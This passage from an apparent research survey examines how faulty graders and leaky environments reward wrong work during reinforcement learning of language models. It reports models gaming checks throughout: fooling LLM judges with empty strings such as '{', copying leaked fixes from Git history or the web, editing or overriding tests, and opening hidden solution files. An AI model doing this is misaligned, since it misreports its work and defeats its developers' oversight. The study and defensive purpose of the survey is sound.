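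Rajan therefore added a step that runs every new test on the correct solution before the judge sees it. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, 65 (62%) rejected the correct solution. Discarding them without replacements would have left only three of the 11 tasks repaired. Letting the model try again raised the number to nine, and a plain request for more tests worked as well as a prompt asking for different ones. Nine may still be too high, because the new step checks only that a test accepts the correct solution, and the judge's opinion is the only evidence that it also rejects the exploit.

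A developer who skipped this step could make an environment worse, because a task with one of those 65 tests added would never reward the correct fix, while a task with weak tests sometimes rewards wrong patches. Checking against a single correct solution is not quite enough either. Zhong and colleagues did that on KernelBench, and their repairs blocked a legitimate way of loading code that the reference solution didn't use. On their terminal tasks, they had another model solve the task honestly after each repair, which tests a wider range of acceptable solutions.

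### Fuzzing a grader

Programmers often test software by feeding it many awkward inputs, a technique called fuzzing. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to graders. The method starts with a task whose answer is known and generates variations, such as a solution that gives two contradictory answers or a program that handles only the inputs in the visible tests. A loose and a strict version of the grader then score each variation. Any variation that the loose version accepts and the strict version rejects gives the developer a specific case to examine.

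Ray tried this on graders with deliberate bugs. A math grader that accepted the first number anywhere in a response passed 83% of wrong answers. A tool-call grader that checked that the required fields were present, but not their contents, passed 87%. A code grader that accepted printed text as proof of a working function passed 56%. The strict versions passed none. Because Ray planted the bugs and designed the inputs to trigger them, these rates are weak evidence of how often real graders fail.

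For mathematics, requiring a marked final answer was the first repair and reduced the errors from 100 in 120 to 28. Checking for contradictory answers then made no difference, and comparing numbers more strictly removed the rest. For code, Ray reduced the errors from 55 in 100 to 26 by no longer accepting printed text, then to zero by adding hidden tests.

Ray also fuzzed software that other people use. Math-verify, an open-source checker for mathematical answers, accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. In all ten, the right value appeared in the text but was not marked as the final answer, so whether they count as wrong depends on what the task asked for. Jsonschema, a checker for structured data, accepted none of 80 bad tool calls, but it could not parse any of them. A false-positive rate of zero may therefore mean only that the grader never judged the answers. Ray recommends reporting a grader's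 error rate together with the number of inputs it could parse.

Ray's optimization experiments used a simple search program instead of a language model. The program chose among prepared answers, some of which contained exploits, and kept those that earned reward. With the buggy mathematics grader, its average reward reached 0.97, while only 15% of its answers were correct. Feedback from a faulty grader was therefore enough to select prepared exploits, but a real policy would have to write them itself.

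Another method is to start with correct work and spoil it. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) does this with AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps. In one task, an agent must request money from coworkers who haven't paid for their share of a dinner. Abrich repeated the last request, so one coworker received it twice, and the tests still passed.

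Abrich checked the app's database for evidence of harm before counting such a pass as an error. Repeating the last action passed in 39 of 48 tasks, but in 33 of those the database recorded no additional change, so Abrich counted only the other six as errors. The tests rejected all 168 runs in which Abrich had removed part of the work or changed a requested value. Abrich read the graders' code and designed the edits by hand, so these figures don't estimate how common the flaw is. A search for cheating might miss this flaw, because the agent finishes the job and also does something nobody asked for.

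### Probe strings for language-model judges

A language-model judge has no list of rules to inspect, but a tester can give it answers it should always reject. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) got the idea for this test from a collapsed training run. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening phrase such as "Solution", and the judge kept rewarding them.

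Zhao and colleagues measured how often language-model judges accept wrong answers, using a test that needs no training. They submitted ten strings, including a blank space, a colon and "Thought process:", as answers to questions from five datasets. Each judge also saw the question and the right answer. None of the strings answers any question, so every acceptance is an error. On average, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted them 67% of the time, LLaMA3-70B-Instruct 81%, GPT-4o 15% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12%.

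Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, but its error rate on the strings was 88% for school arithmetic and 62% for a set of general reasoning problems. Hiding the question and showing only the two answers cut those rates to zero and 50%. Error rates also varied widely with the questions. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted fewer than 1% of the strings on a set of questions from many subjects but 28% on competition mathematics, so a developer should test a judge with the questions that the policy will face.

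Some newer judges do much better. Lyu and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, with 14 strings on 471 mathematics problems. It accepted "Thought process:" 1.5% of the time, "True" 0.4% of the time and never accepted the other 12.

A probe is useful for forecasting only if its results match what happens in training. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They began with rule-based graders for mathematics, which accepted almost no wrong answers but rejected about 14% of correct ones, often because of formatting. To recover the correct answers, they had a language model recheck the answers the rules rejected. They used a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and a version of it that they had fine-tuned to judge more accurately.

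After about 450 training steps, the policy began to exploit the fine-tuned judge by answering with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. It never exploited the original, less accurate judge or a third judge, xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first.

| | Original judge | Fine-tuned judge | xVerify-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted answers that were correct | 68% | 73% | 90% |
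| Share of correct answers accepted | 49% | 62% | 78% |
| Empty symbols accepted | 23.6% | 29.5% | 0.2% |
| Gibberish accepted | 20.8% | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| False claims of authority accepted | 21.7% | 35.0% | 0.2% |
| Exploited in training | No | Yes | No |

The probes correctly singled out xVerify-3B as safe but were less helpful in separating the other two. Compared with the fine-tuned judge, the original judge accepted nearly as many empty symbols and twice as much gibberish, yet the policy exploited only the fine-tuned judge. Huang and colleagues suggest their policy was too weak to find the original judge's flaws, in which case a stronger policy might exploit it.

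Averages over many strings may also have hidden an important difference between the judges. When Lyu and colleagues tested exact strings, the fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the original accepted it on 13%. They then trained identical starting policies against each judge on hard problems. The policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one, even though the fine-tuned judge was again more accurate (0.979 versus 0.933).

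The false-positive rate for one string can differ by up to 67 percentage points from the average for similar strings. A tester therefore needs to try the exact strings a policy is likely to write.

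## What happens when a model trains on a faulty grader

A grader that accepts wrong work rewards mistakes, but this does not necessarily make them more common. Testing whether it does requires training one model with the faulty grader and another with a better one. Rajan called this comparison the natural next step after auditing coding tasks, and Chuyifei Zhang carried it out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*.

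### One set of exercises, two sets of tests

Zhang used MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and MBPP+, a later extension with about 105 extra tests per exercise. Programs earned reward by passing the original tests in one arm of the experiment and the extra tests in the other. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, on 250 exercises for 400 steps of GRPO. Both arms had the same exercises, settings and computing budget, and Zhang ran each five times with matching random seeds. Before collecting the data, Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, specifying the measurements and the criteria for judging them.

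Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and used them to audit the original tests:

leakiness of an exercise = programs that pass the original tests but fail the extra ones ÷ programs that pass the original tests

If eight of the 16 programs pass the original tests and two of those eight fail the extra ones, the leakiness is 25%. Zhang calculated the same share for each exercise among the programs rewarded during training. The two figures had a rank correlation of 0.80 across 216 exercises, where 1 would mean that the exercises were in the same order on both measures. Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlation (0.79). In the 77 exercises that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% in the others. The correlations for two other models of similar size were 0.81 and 0.70.

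The audit therefore predicted which exercises' original tests would reward suspect programs. But both figures rely on the same pair of test suites, and the audit sampled the same model that was then trained, so the correlation would have been low only if training had moved the errors to different exercises. The audit is also a sample from the starting policy, so it can't show that a feature of the environment predicts more than such a sample would. And 16 programs were too few to find every flaw, since training exposed weak tests in 74 exercises that the audit had marked as clean.

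Zhang classified all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that 47.57% were truly wrong. The others failed for reasons such as a faulty extra test, an input that the exercise didn't allow, or a time limit. This percentage depends on the rules for excusing a failure. Two earlier versions of the rules gave 68.84% and 59.91%, and each revision excused more programs. The errors cluster in a few exercises, so the 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%.

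Rewarding these programs did little measurable harm to the model's ability. On 292 exercises kept out of training, the model trained with the extra tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher than the model trained with the original tests. The upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance for calling the original tests no worse. The original tests mainly affected the measurement of progress, by making the reward during training look 8.37 points higher.

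This is less reassuring than it sounds, because training improved the held-out scores by only about two points in either arm. A loss of 0.75 points would erase more than a third of that improvement, and a loss of 1.5 points would erase most of it.

### Why the errors did not spread

If the policy had learned to exploit the weak tests, the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests should have risen. Such programs appeared from the first steps, and their share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference small enough to be chance.

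Zhang also sampled the untrained models on 11 exercises where the same wrong output repeatedly earned reward. On nine of them, that output was at least as common among the untrained models' wrongly accepted programs as among the trained models'. On the exercise with the most such errors, all 55 truly wrong programs were different, whereas a model that had learned a single trick would probably have repeated programs.

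As in the DeepChem example, GRPO gives every passing program in a group the same advantage, whether it is correct or wrong, which helps explain why the share stayed flat. If three correct programs and one wrong one pass in a group of eight, both kinds become more common, but wrong programs should remain about a quarter of those rewarded. In groups where every passing program is wrong, only wrong programs are reinforced, but the share of such groups didn't grow either.

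This evidence is why Zhang describes the errors as "selected, not taught". Zhang tried to extend it to the two other models by training each for 800 steps with three seeds, and again found no growth. The experiment could detect a rise of about half a point per 100 steps in one model, but in the other it would have missed a four-point rise over the whole run about 63% of the time.

These results don't show what a larger model would do. Models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters writing short programs mostly make honest mistakes, and they may be unable to work out what a test leaves unchecked. A stronger model might do so within the first few steps or only after thousands, and a 400-step experiment on small models can't rule out either. On the held-out exercises with the weakest original tests, the model trained on original tests finished 1.60 points behind, which may be a sign of harm. But Zhang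 looked for this gap only after seeing the data, and a second model showed a gap of similar size in the opposite direction.

### Random errors cancel out, but persistent ones do not

Reinforcement learning can tolerate a surprising amount of error if the errors are random. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also trained on MBPP, with the larger model Qwen3 8B. They chose groups of rollouts at random and reversed every test result in them, so that passes became failures and failures became passes. Reversing all the rewards in a group also reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, a rollout whose advantage should be A gets, on average:

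(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

With 20% noise, a correct program that should have an advantage of 2 gets 1.2 on average. The updates still point in the right direction but are weaker. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the grader would not consistently accept any particular wrong program.

The model's average score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the noise-free score at every noise level tested up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%, but fell substantially at 40%. These estimates are imprecise. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Reversing the results of single rollouts did more damage than reversing whole groups, probably because it changes which rollouts in a group look best. At 10% noise, the best scores were 0.864 with single rollouts reversed and 0.891 with whole groups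 reversed, compared with 0.900 without noise.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) offers a more general rule for random errors. If the grader accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones, the model should keep learning, only more slowly. By this rule, a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones is usable.

The rule can fail badly when the errors are consistent. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a grader that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of its answers and still did most of the arithmetic properly. When the word was "python", the model wrote something that looked like Python code and made up the output. *Checking the Checkers* reports accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and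 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for an accurate grader.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a pattern as the average advantage an accurate grader would give to rollouts containing it. It is positive if answers with the pattern are better than average and negative if they are worse. A pattern that is common at the start and has a negative conditional advantage tends to make training collapse, because rewarding it reinforces bad work. If a common pattern's conditional advantage is positive, progress tends to stop early, since the model soon gets full reward whether or not its answers are right. Rare patterns usually matter less and tend to die out if they accompany bad answers, but they can still spread if they accompany good ones.

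A grader with a lower overall error rate can still produce a less accurate model. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues used a grader that accepted answers close enough to the right one, whether too high or too low, and the model's accuracy levelled off early. They then used a grader that accepted near misses on one side only. It made strictly fewer errors, yet the model's accuracy ended up lower, perhaps because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate.

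Rejecting correct answers did less damage in these experiments than accepting wrong ones. Even a grader that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. One model got around this grader by switching to Chinese, and another by adding repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

The weak MBPP tests are also consistent, since they accept the same wrong program every time, but they caused no collapse. This is probably because a word such as "python" earns reward on every problem, so every group can reinforce it, whereas a wrong program that passes the tests for one exercise is usually no use on the next. If so, the number of flaws in a set of tasks matters less for forecasting than whether one habit can exploit many of them.

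### Training agents to fix bugs

Experiments with larger models and longer tasks have given mixed results. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Yikai Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on SWE-Gym, a collection of bug-fixing tasks from real Python projects. They examined 1,854 different patches that passed the tests. For 26.1% of them, they confirmed that the patch was wrong by finding a case where it broke something that had worked before. Another 37.3% were uncertain.

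Zhang and colleagues turned some of these cases into new tests for 143 of their 512 training tasks, then trained with and without the new tests. The new tests lowered the reward on those 143 tasks by about 13 points, mostly through stricter marking. The reward fell by about as much when they applied the new tests to patches from the runs trained without them. In the two pairs of runs they compared, training with the new tests made the model only 0.4 and 1.8 points more likely to pass them. In the runs without the new tests, the share of passing patches that those tests would have rejected stayed at about 19% throughout, so these errors didn't spread either.

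Scores on two held-out benchmarks changed by −0.1 and +1.1 points, well within the variation between runs. But those benchmarks also have weak tests, so the scores could not show whether the model was writing fewer wrong patches. The new tests also caught only a quarter of the known kind of error. Correcting the opposite fault helped more. Zhang and colleagues removed or repaired tasks whose graders rejected correct fixes, and models trained on the resulting set scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher.

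Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, found a clearer benefit from stronger tests. They took 4,889 tasks in which a plausible but wrong patch had earned full reward, and trained Qwen3.5-4B on them with either the original tests or strengthened ones. The model trained with strengthened tests solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified problems after 200 steps, while the one trained with the original tests never scored above 55.5% in 350 steps. This gap is larger than the one or two points by which repeated runs on the same data typically varied in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but Liu and colleagues ran each version only once, so the result isn't conclusive.

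Weak tests may have harmed training here without teaching the model to cheat. Liu and colleagues retire a task once all eight rollouts in a group pass, to focus training on tasks the model hasn't mastered. By step 250, this had removed 40.9% of the tasks under the original tests and 29.0% under the strengthened ones. The model trained with weak tests probably lost practice on bugs it couldn't yet fix. Every task in this experiment also started with weak tests, whereas Zhang and colleagues strengthened the tests for only about a quarter of theirs.

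### Graders that follow a rubric

For open-ended questions, developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, and have a language model check whether an answer meets each one. If the grader reads rubrics leniently, the model being trained could learn one habit that exploits this flaw on many questions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one, and checked both against a panel of three more advanced models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

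Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the grader had just started to credit and calculated what share of them, weighted by importance, all three panel models rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate.

| | Weak grader, medical | Weak grader, science | Strong grader, medical | Strong grader, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
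| Criteria wrongly credited before training | 10.3% | 19.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate during training | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The exploitation rate can rise simply because a model has stopped improving and earns fewer deserved credits, so the undeserved ones make up a larger share. But other evidence also indicates that the weak grader misdirected training. Its reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader kept most of its gain to the end. Under the weak grader, the exploitation rate also rose by about 25 points for larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters,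 so the small size of the first policy was not the cause.

Error rates before training correctly predicted which grader would make more errors during training but underestimated the difference. The weak grader wrongly credited about two to four times as many criteria as the strong one before training, and about seven times as many during it. The kinds of error hardly changed. In roughly a third of these errors, for example, the grader credited a criterion with several parts when the answer covered only some of them. The policy seems to have produced more of the answers the grader already wrongly accepted, which is expected if vague or partial answers earn credit on many questions.

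The panel is an imperfect standard. Mahmoud and colleagues scored all the models against human experts on a scale of 0 to 100, weighting passes and failures equally. The panel's members scored between 79 and 82, the strong grader scored 80, and the weak grader scored about 75. When the panel and the strong grader disagree, the panel may be wrong, so the exploitation rates for the strong grader are uncertain. The contrast with the weak grader is more certain, though Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once with each combination of grader and subject.

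A more accurate grader also can't correct a rubric that leaves things out, because a grader could apply that rubric without error and still reward flawed answers. When a model was trained on medical questions with the strong grader, judges who followed the rubric preferred its answers to the untrained model's for 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded an answer for including something, and the trained model wrote longer answers with more false claims.

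### How far an error rate can predict harm

Error rates are most useful for locating wrongly paid reward. In the MBPP experiment, half of it came from only 18 of the 250 exercises, so a developer could inspect those tests first. (Some of the 18 are on the list because of mistakes in the extra tests.)

It is much harder to predict whether the model will get worse. *Checking the Checkers* describes ten runs that trained on mathematics problems against the same judge and differed only in their random seeds. Five collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. The judge's error rate before training was the same for all ten, so at best it could have been used to estimate how likely a run was to collapse.

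The error rate can also change as the policy improves. In another study that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, a judge rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. A developer who tests a judge only on the starting policy's answers may therefore underestimate how often it will accept wrong answers later in training. *Checking the Checkers* notes, however, that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

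A forecast of harm needs to consider what the wrongly accepted programs have in common. A developer could start with the 16 programs per exercise that Chuyifei Zhang sampled before training and sort the wrongly accepted ones by the habit behind them. The developer could then count the exercises on which each habit is rewarded and check whether it usually appears in good programs or bad ones. A habit that is common, is rewarded on many exercises and usually appears in bad programs would be a stronger reason to delay a training run than a high average error rate.

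## Leaked answers and tests the model can see or edit

Even a grader that never accepts wrong work can reward a model that skipped the task. If the sandbox for the DeepChem task contained the finished fix, a model could copy it, and the tests would correctly pass it. The false-positive rate would not reveal this, because it measures only how often wrong answers pass. An inspector also has to check what the model can reach from inside the sandbox.

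In some environments the model can find the answer in the project's history, on the web or in a stray file. In others it can read the tests. The DeepChem test checks for nine rows, so a model that had read it could write code that always reports nine. If the model can also edit the tests, it can change the nine to whatever number its code produces. An environment can have all of these flaws, and fixing one doesn't fix the others.

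### Answers within reach

Bug-fixing tasks usually come from real projects whose programmers fixed the bug long ago. Most projects keep their files in Git, a program that stores every saved version. The sandbox should hold the project from before the fix, but a careless copy also includes later versions, which contain the fix. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents that found later code this way during the SWE-bench Verified evaluation.

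Developers have seen the same behaviour during training. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a report on a system for training agents, describes a model that found the official fix in the project's history or downloaded the project's source code from the web. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a model that was supposed to write a missing piece of a program copied it from a folder left over from an earlier build.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) compares training with and without a barrier to such lookups. Alibaba's Qwen team trained a coding model on bug-fixing tasks after removing the obvious leaks, including later versions of each project and the links to its online copy. In the later stages of training, the model still learned to reconnect its local copy to the online one or download the history by other means. The team kept network access because agents need it to install software and read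 documentation. It added a rule that blocked any command that appeared to fetch a code repository and returned a message that the action was prohibited. After reading rollouts by hand, the team concluded that the rule had effectively eliminated the hacking.

The comparison is less precise than it could be because the team plotted scores on SWE-bench Verified over the course of training. In the run without the blocker, those scores mix bug-fixing with copying, so they don't show in what share of rollouts the model looked up an answer. Reading by hand could also miss a lookup that resembles an ordinary command. Even so, the result is a warning for forecasters, because an inspector who checked these environments for the known leaks before training would have found none, and the model still found other routes as it became more capable.

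Xiaomi's experience with its MiMo-V2.6 models supports the same conclusion. According to its technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), one model working on a bug in the plotting library matplotlib decided to fetch the relevant files from the latest version. Xiaomi deleted stored files that might contain solutions, including some outside the project's folder, and cut the sandboxes off from the network. It then had a "hack agent" look for remaining shortcuts, closed the ones the agent found, and ran the agent again on the repaired environments.

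CMLKevin and Sun (2026) report in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that two-thirds of the training environments Xiaomi released had leaks in their Git logs. They link to an account of MiMo's reward hacking by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, but they do not explain how they counted the leaks or whether MiMo used the leaks in training. Xiaomi may also have trained on cleaner versions than the ones it released. The two-thirds figure does not measure how often models exploited the leaks.

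### How much a model gains by looking up the fix

Cursor measured how often finished models retrieve leaked answers in a June 2026 evaluation. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an automated auditor that read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro without knowing which had passed. The auditor found that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful attempts. The model found the fix on the public web in 57% of all attempts and in the project's history in another 9%.

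Jain then removed the history and blocked all internet access except to approved sources of software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

These numbers imply that Opus 4.8 often copied fixes it could have worked out itself. If it copied the fix in 63% of its successes, it copied on about 55% of all tasks (0.63 × 87.1%), yet its score fell by only 14 points when it could no longer copy. Part of that drop may come from losing legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation.

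A leak can therefore affect training on easy tasks as well as hard ones. GRPO would reinforce a copied fix as strongly as an original one, and a penalty for long attempts would favour the copy. Under the penalty that Golubev and colleagues used with a 40-turn limit, an original fix that took 25 turns would get a reward of 0.5, while a copied fix that took 10 turns would get 1. A model could then learn to copy fixes for bugs it could already fix itself.

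The same leak affected models very differently. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark covering several programming languages, sealing the environment lowered Opus 4.8's score by 9.1 points at its highest setting and GPT-5.5's by 3.4 points at its highest listed setting. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. A developer who had tested the environment only with Opus 4.6 might have decided that the leak was harmless. Jain also saw more attempts to hack when the prompt included an instruction to keep working without stopping.

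Whether looking up a fix counts as cheating depends on the purpose of the task. A programmer would sensibly use a fix that someone else had already written, and Jain accepts that some evaluations should leave the web open. NIST can count a model's behaviour in an evaluation as cheating even if it breaks no explicit rule. In training, the designer usually wants the model to learn how to find and repair bugs, but copying teaches it to search for existing fixes instead.

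That habit may persist after the leaks are gone. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) evaluates coding models in a sandbox designed to keep answers out. The sandbox has no outside network access and no later versions in the project's history, so the models can look for answers only on the local machine. All the models get the same tools and instructions, so the paper attributes any difference in their behaviour to how developers trained them. But testing finished models cannot show which part of training produced a habit. Finding out whether leaks did would require training two copies of a model, one with leaks and one without, and testing both in the sandbox.

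### Reading and editing the tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how much access to tests matters. It uses coding tasks with tests altered to contradict the task description, so no program can follow the description and pass. In one task, a correct program should count two integers that meet certain conditions, but the altered test requires three. Another version of the benchmark keeps the original test and adds a contradictory one. The prompt tells the model to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so every pass is a sign of cheating.

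A language model wrote the altered tests, and some did not work. The researchers therefore ran the official fix and an empty patch against each altered SWE-bench task and discarded any task that either one passed, which left 349. The researchers had no official solutions for the 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, so they could not check those this way.

All the results come from evaluating models after training. By default, the models could read and edit the tests. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests had a single altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks whose tests had a single altered value.

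The researchers then varied access on the SWE-bench tasks:

| Access to tests | Effect on cheating | Effect on the original, solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and edit | High for most of the models tested | Baseline |
| Read only | Prevents edits but leaves other methods | Close to the baseline |
| Hidden | Falls almost to zero | Scores fall |

Read-only access helped most with models that cheat mainly by editing. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their successful cheats on the contradictory tasks. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. Some of their programs checked for the test's inputs and returned the expected answers. Others counted how often the test had called them and changed their answers accordingly, or returned an object that evaluated as equal to anything the test compared it with. These methods require knowing what the test checks, but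 they don't require editing the test file.

An inspector should therefore record read access and edit access as separate features. Making the tests read-only in a training environment would remove any reward for editing them, but the model could still be rewarded for tailoring its program to them. *ImpossibleBench* does not show whether a model in training would switch from editing tests to tailoring programs, because it did not train any models.

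Hiding the tests is safer, but it made the original tasks harder because models use test results to find their own mistakes. Hidden tests can also leak. Jain found one attempt in which the model had obtained the hidden test files and hard-coded the expected error message into its program.

Access to the tests explains only part of the cheating, so a prediction based only on test-file permissions would miss large differences. On the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under one prompt and 1% under a stricter one that told it to stop and report flawed tests. Wording mattered less on the SWE-bench version, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%. Letting models hand the SWE-bench task to a human lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

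### Training with and without the loophole

The cleanest evidence that this kind of flaw causes hacking comes from an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. In one version of the environment, the grader checked the model's program by calling a function named `run_tests()`. If the model defined a function with that name, its version replaced the real one. The prompt mentioned the function's name but didn't say that the model could replace it. *SimHack* reuses this loophole to study when hacking becomes the dominant behaviour.

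A response counted as a hack if the program passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. The researchers trained it for 200 steps of GRPO, with 16 rollouts per problem and three random seeds for each condition. When the loophole was open, the model found it after about 80 to 100 steps.

| | Untrained model | Trained without the loophole | Trained with the loophole |
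|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks on evaluation problems | About 0% | About 0% | About 79% |
| Correct programs that also replaced the tests | Not given | Not given | About 14% |

By the end of training, the model replaced the tests in about 93% of its responses, including many where it had solved the problem. Training on the same problems without the loophole produced almost no hacks, so the problems and the learning method alone did not cause the behaviour.

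The environment without the loophole also left out the hint, a sentence naming the test function, so the comparison shows the combined effect of the loophole and the hint. Without the hint, a model might have taken longer to discover the loophole. The hint alone had little effect on the untrained model.

A rate of 0.09% sounds negligible, but the arithmetic of GRPO shows how it can grow. With 256 rollouts per step, the starting model would replace the tests about once every four steps, or about 18 times in 80 steps if the rate stayed the same. Suppose one of these attempts passes on a hard problem that the other 15 rollouts fail. Ignoring the small extra reward for formatting, the mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is about 0.24. The hack then has an advantage of:

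(1 − 0.0625) ÷ 0.24 ≈ 3.9

This is nearly twice the advantage of 2 that each passing patch had in the DeepChem example. The update reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rarer in its group. Replacing the tests works on every problem, so it can receive this advantage again on the next one.

A forecaster could have predicted this by combining two easy measurements. A sample of 3,000 responses from the starting model would contain about three attempts, which a reader might dismiss as noise. Submitting one rigged program would show that the grader accepts the trick, and reading the grader's code would show that it does so on every problem, which counting exploits in the sample would not reveal.

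The researchers tried other versions of the loophole, with one run each, and the model learned to hack within 200 steps in all of them. When the prompt explained in more detail what the test function should do, the hacking rate reached only about 21%, so part of the behaviour in the main experiment may have come from a vague prompt. In two versions that put the test function in the prompt for the model to return, even the untrained model sometimes hacked.

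They also left the loophole open and used the real tests to identify hacks during training. Discarding every hack before the update kept the final hacking rate to 0.9%, but attempts to replace the tests still became more common. Penalizing the hacks instead kept the rate near zero. The attempts may have kept spreading under the filter because it removed only outright hacks, so an attempt that accompanied a correct program still earned reward.

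In *Investigating reward hacking*, by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, Qwen 3 models learned to hack more slowly than expected during reinforcement learning, even though many kinds of exploit were available. EleutherAI also fine-tuned models on examples of exploits and evaluated them on 13 new kinds. Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of these when prompted to look for them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, but Qwen used less than 5%.

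Both models could find the exploits, but Qwen did so less readily without prompting. EleutherAI suspects that this is connected to Qwen's slow start in reinforcement learning. However, the LeetCode model, also from the Qwen 3 family, learned to hack within 100 steps. The LeetCode environment had a single loophole that worked on every problem, and its prompt named the function to replace. Those features may explain why that model learned to hack so quickly, but the experiments also differed in model size and task.

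### Loopholes planted on purpose

In most studies, researchers have to decide afterwards whether an attempt was a hack, by reading it or asking another model to judge. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* avoids this by planting loopholes and recording every use of them. Roth, Samanta and colleagues took text games such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi and gave the player access to a simulated set of files.

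In some games, one of the files contains the solution, and the program records a hack whenever the model opens that file. In others, the model can read the game's code and exploit a deliberate bug. Some two-player games include a file with the opponent's instructions. Some include a file whose contents the program shows the opponent, so a player can try to manipulate them.

Roth and colleagues evaluated 12 finished models on 21 games. Each trial consisted of three games in a row and counted as a hack if the model used a planted loophole in any of them.

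| Planted loophole | Average share of trials with a hack | GPT-5.4 | Grok 4.1 Fast | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution in a hidden file | 12.7% | 0% | 56.3% | 10% |
| Bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 28% | 32% | 28% |
| Opponent's instructions readable | 17.5% | 2.9% | 25.7% | 60% |
| Opponent's instructions editable | 3.8% | 2.9% | 0% | 5.7% |

The models ranked differently on each loophole. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited bugs as often as GLM-5.1, which read its opponent's instructions in most trials. A developer who tested a model only with hidden answers would have learned little about how often it exploits bugs. Small differences in the table mean little because each model had only 25 trials with the planted bugs. Rates of 28% and 32% differ by a single trial.

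Because the designers know where the loopholes are, they can also measure how often models leave one alone, which can't be learned from collections of recorded cases. The games detect exactly what a model does but not why, so a model that opens a hidden file out of curiosity and ignores the contents is counted as a hacker. They also don't record when a model finds a flaw the designers didn't plan. Training a model in these games, with some loopholes open and others closed, would show whether its initial hack rates predict which loopholes it later exploits.

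Telling the models that hacking was forbidden made them hack less often but did not stop it entirely. In a separate test, three models each played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier games. Once a model had opened the hidden solution, it almost always did so again.

### What a script can find before training

A script can search for traces of many of these flaws without running the model. A developer who has the official fix knows what a leaked answer would look like, and one who controls the grader can test its defences directly.

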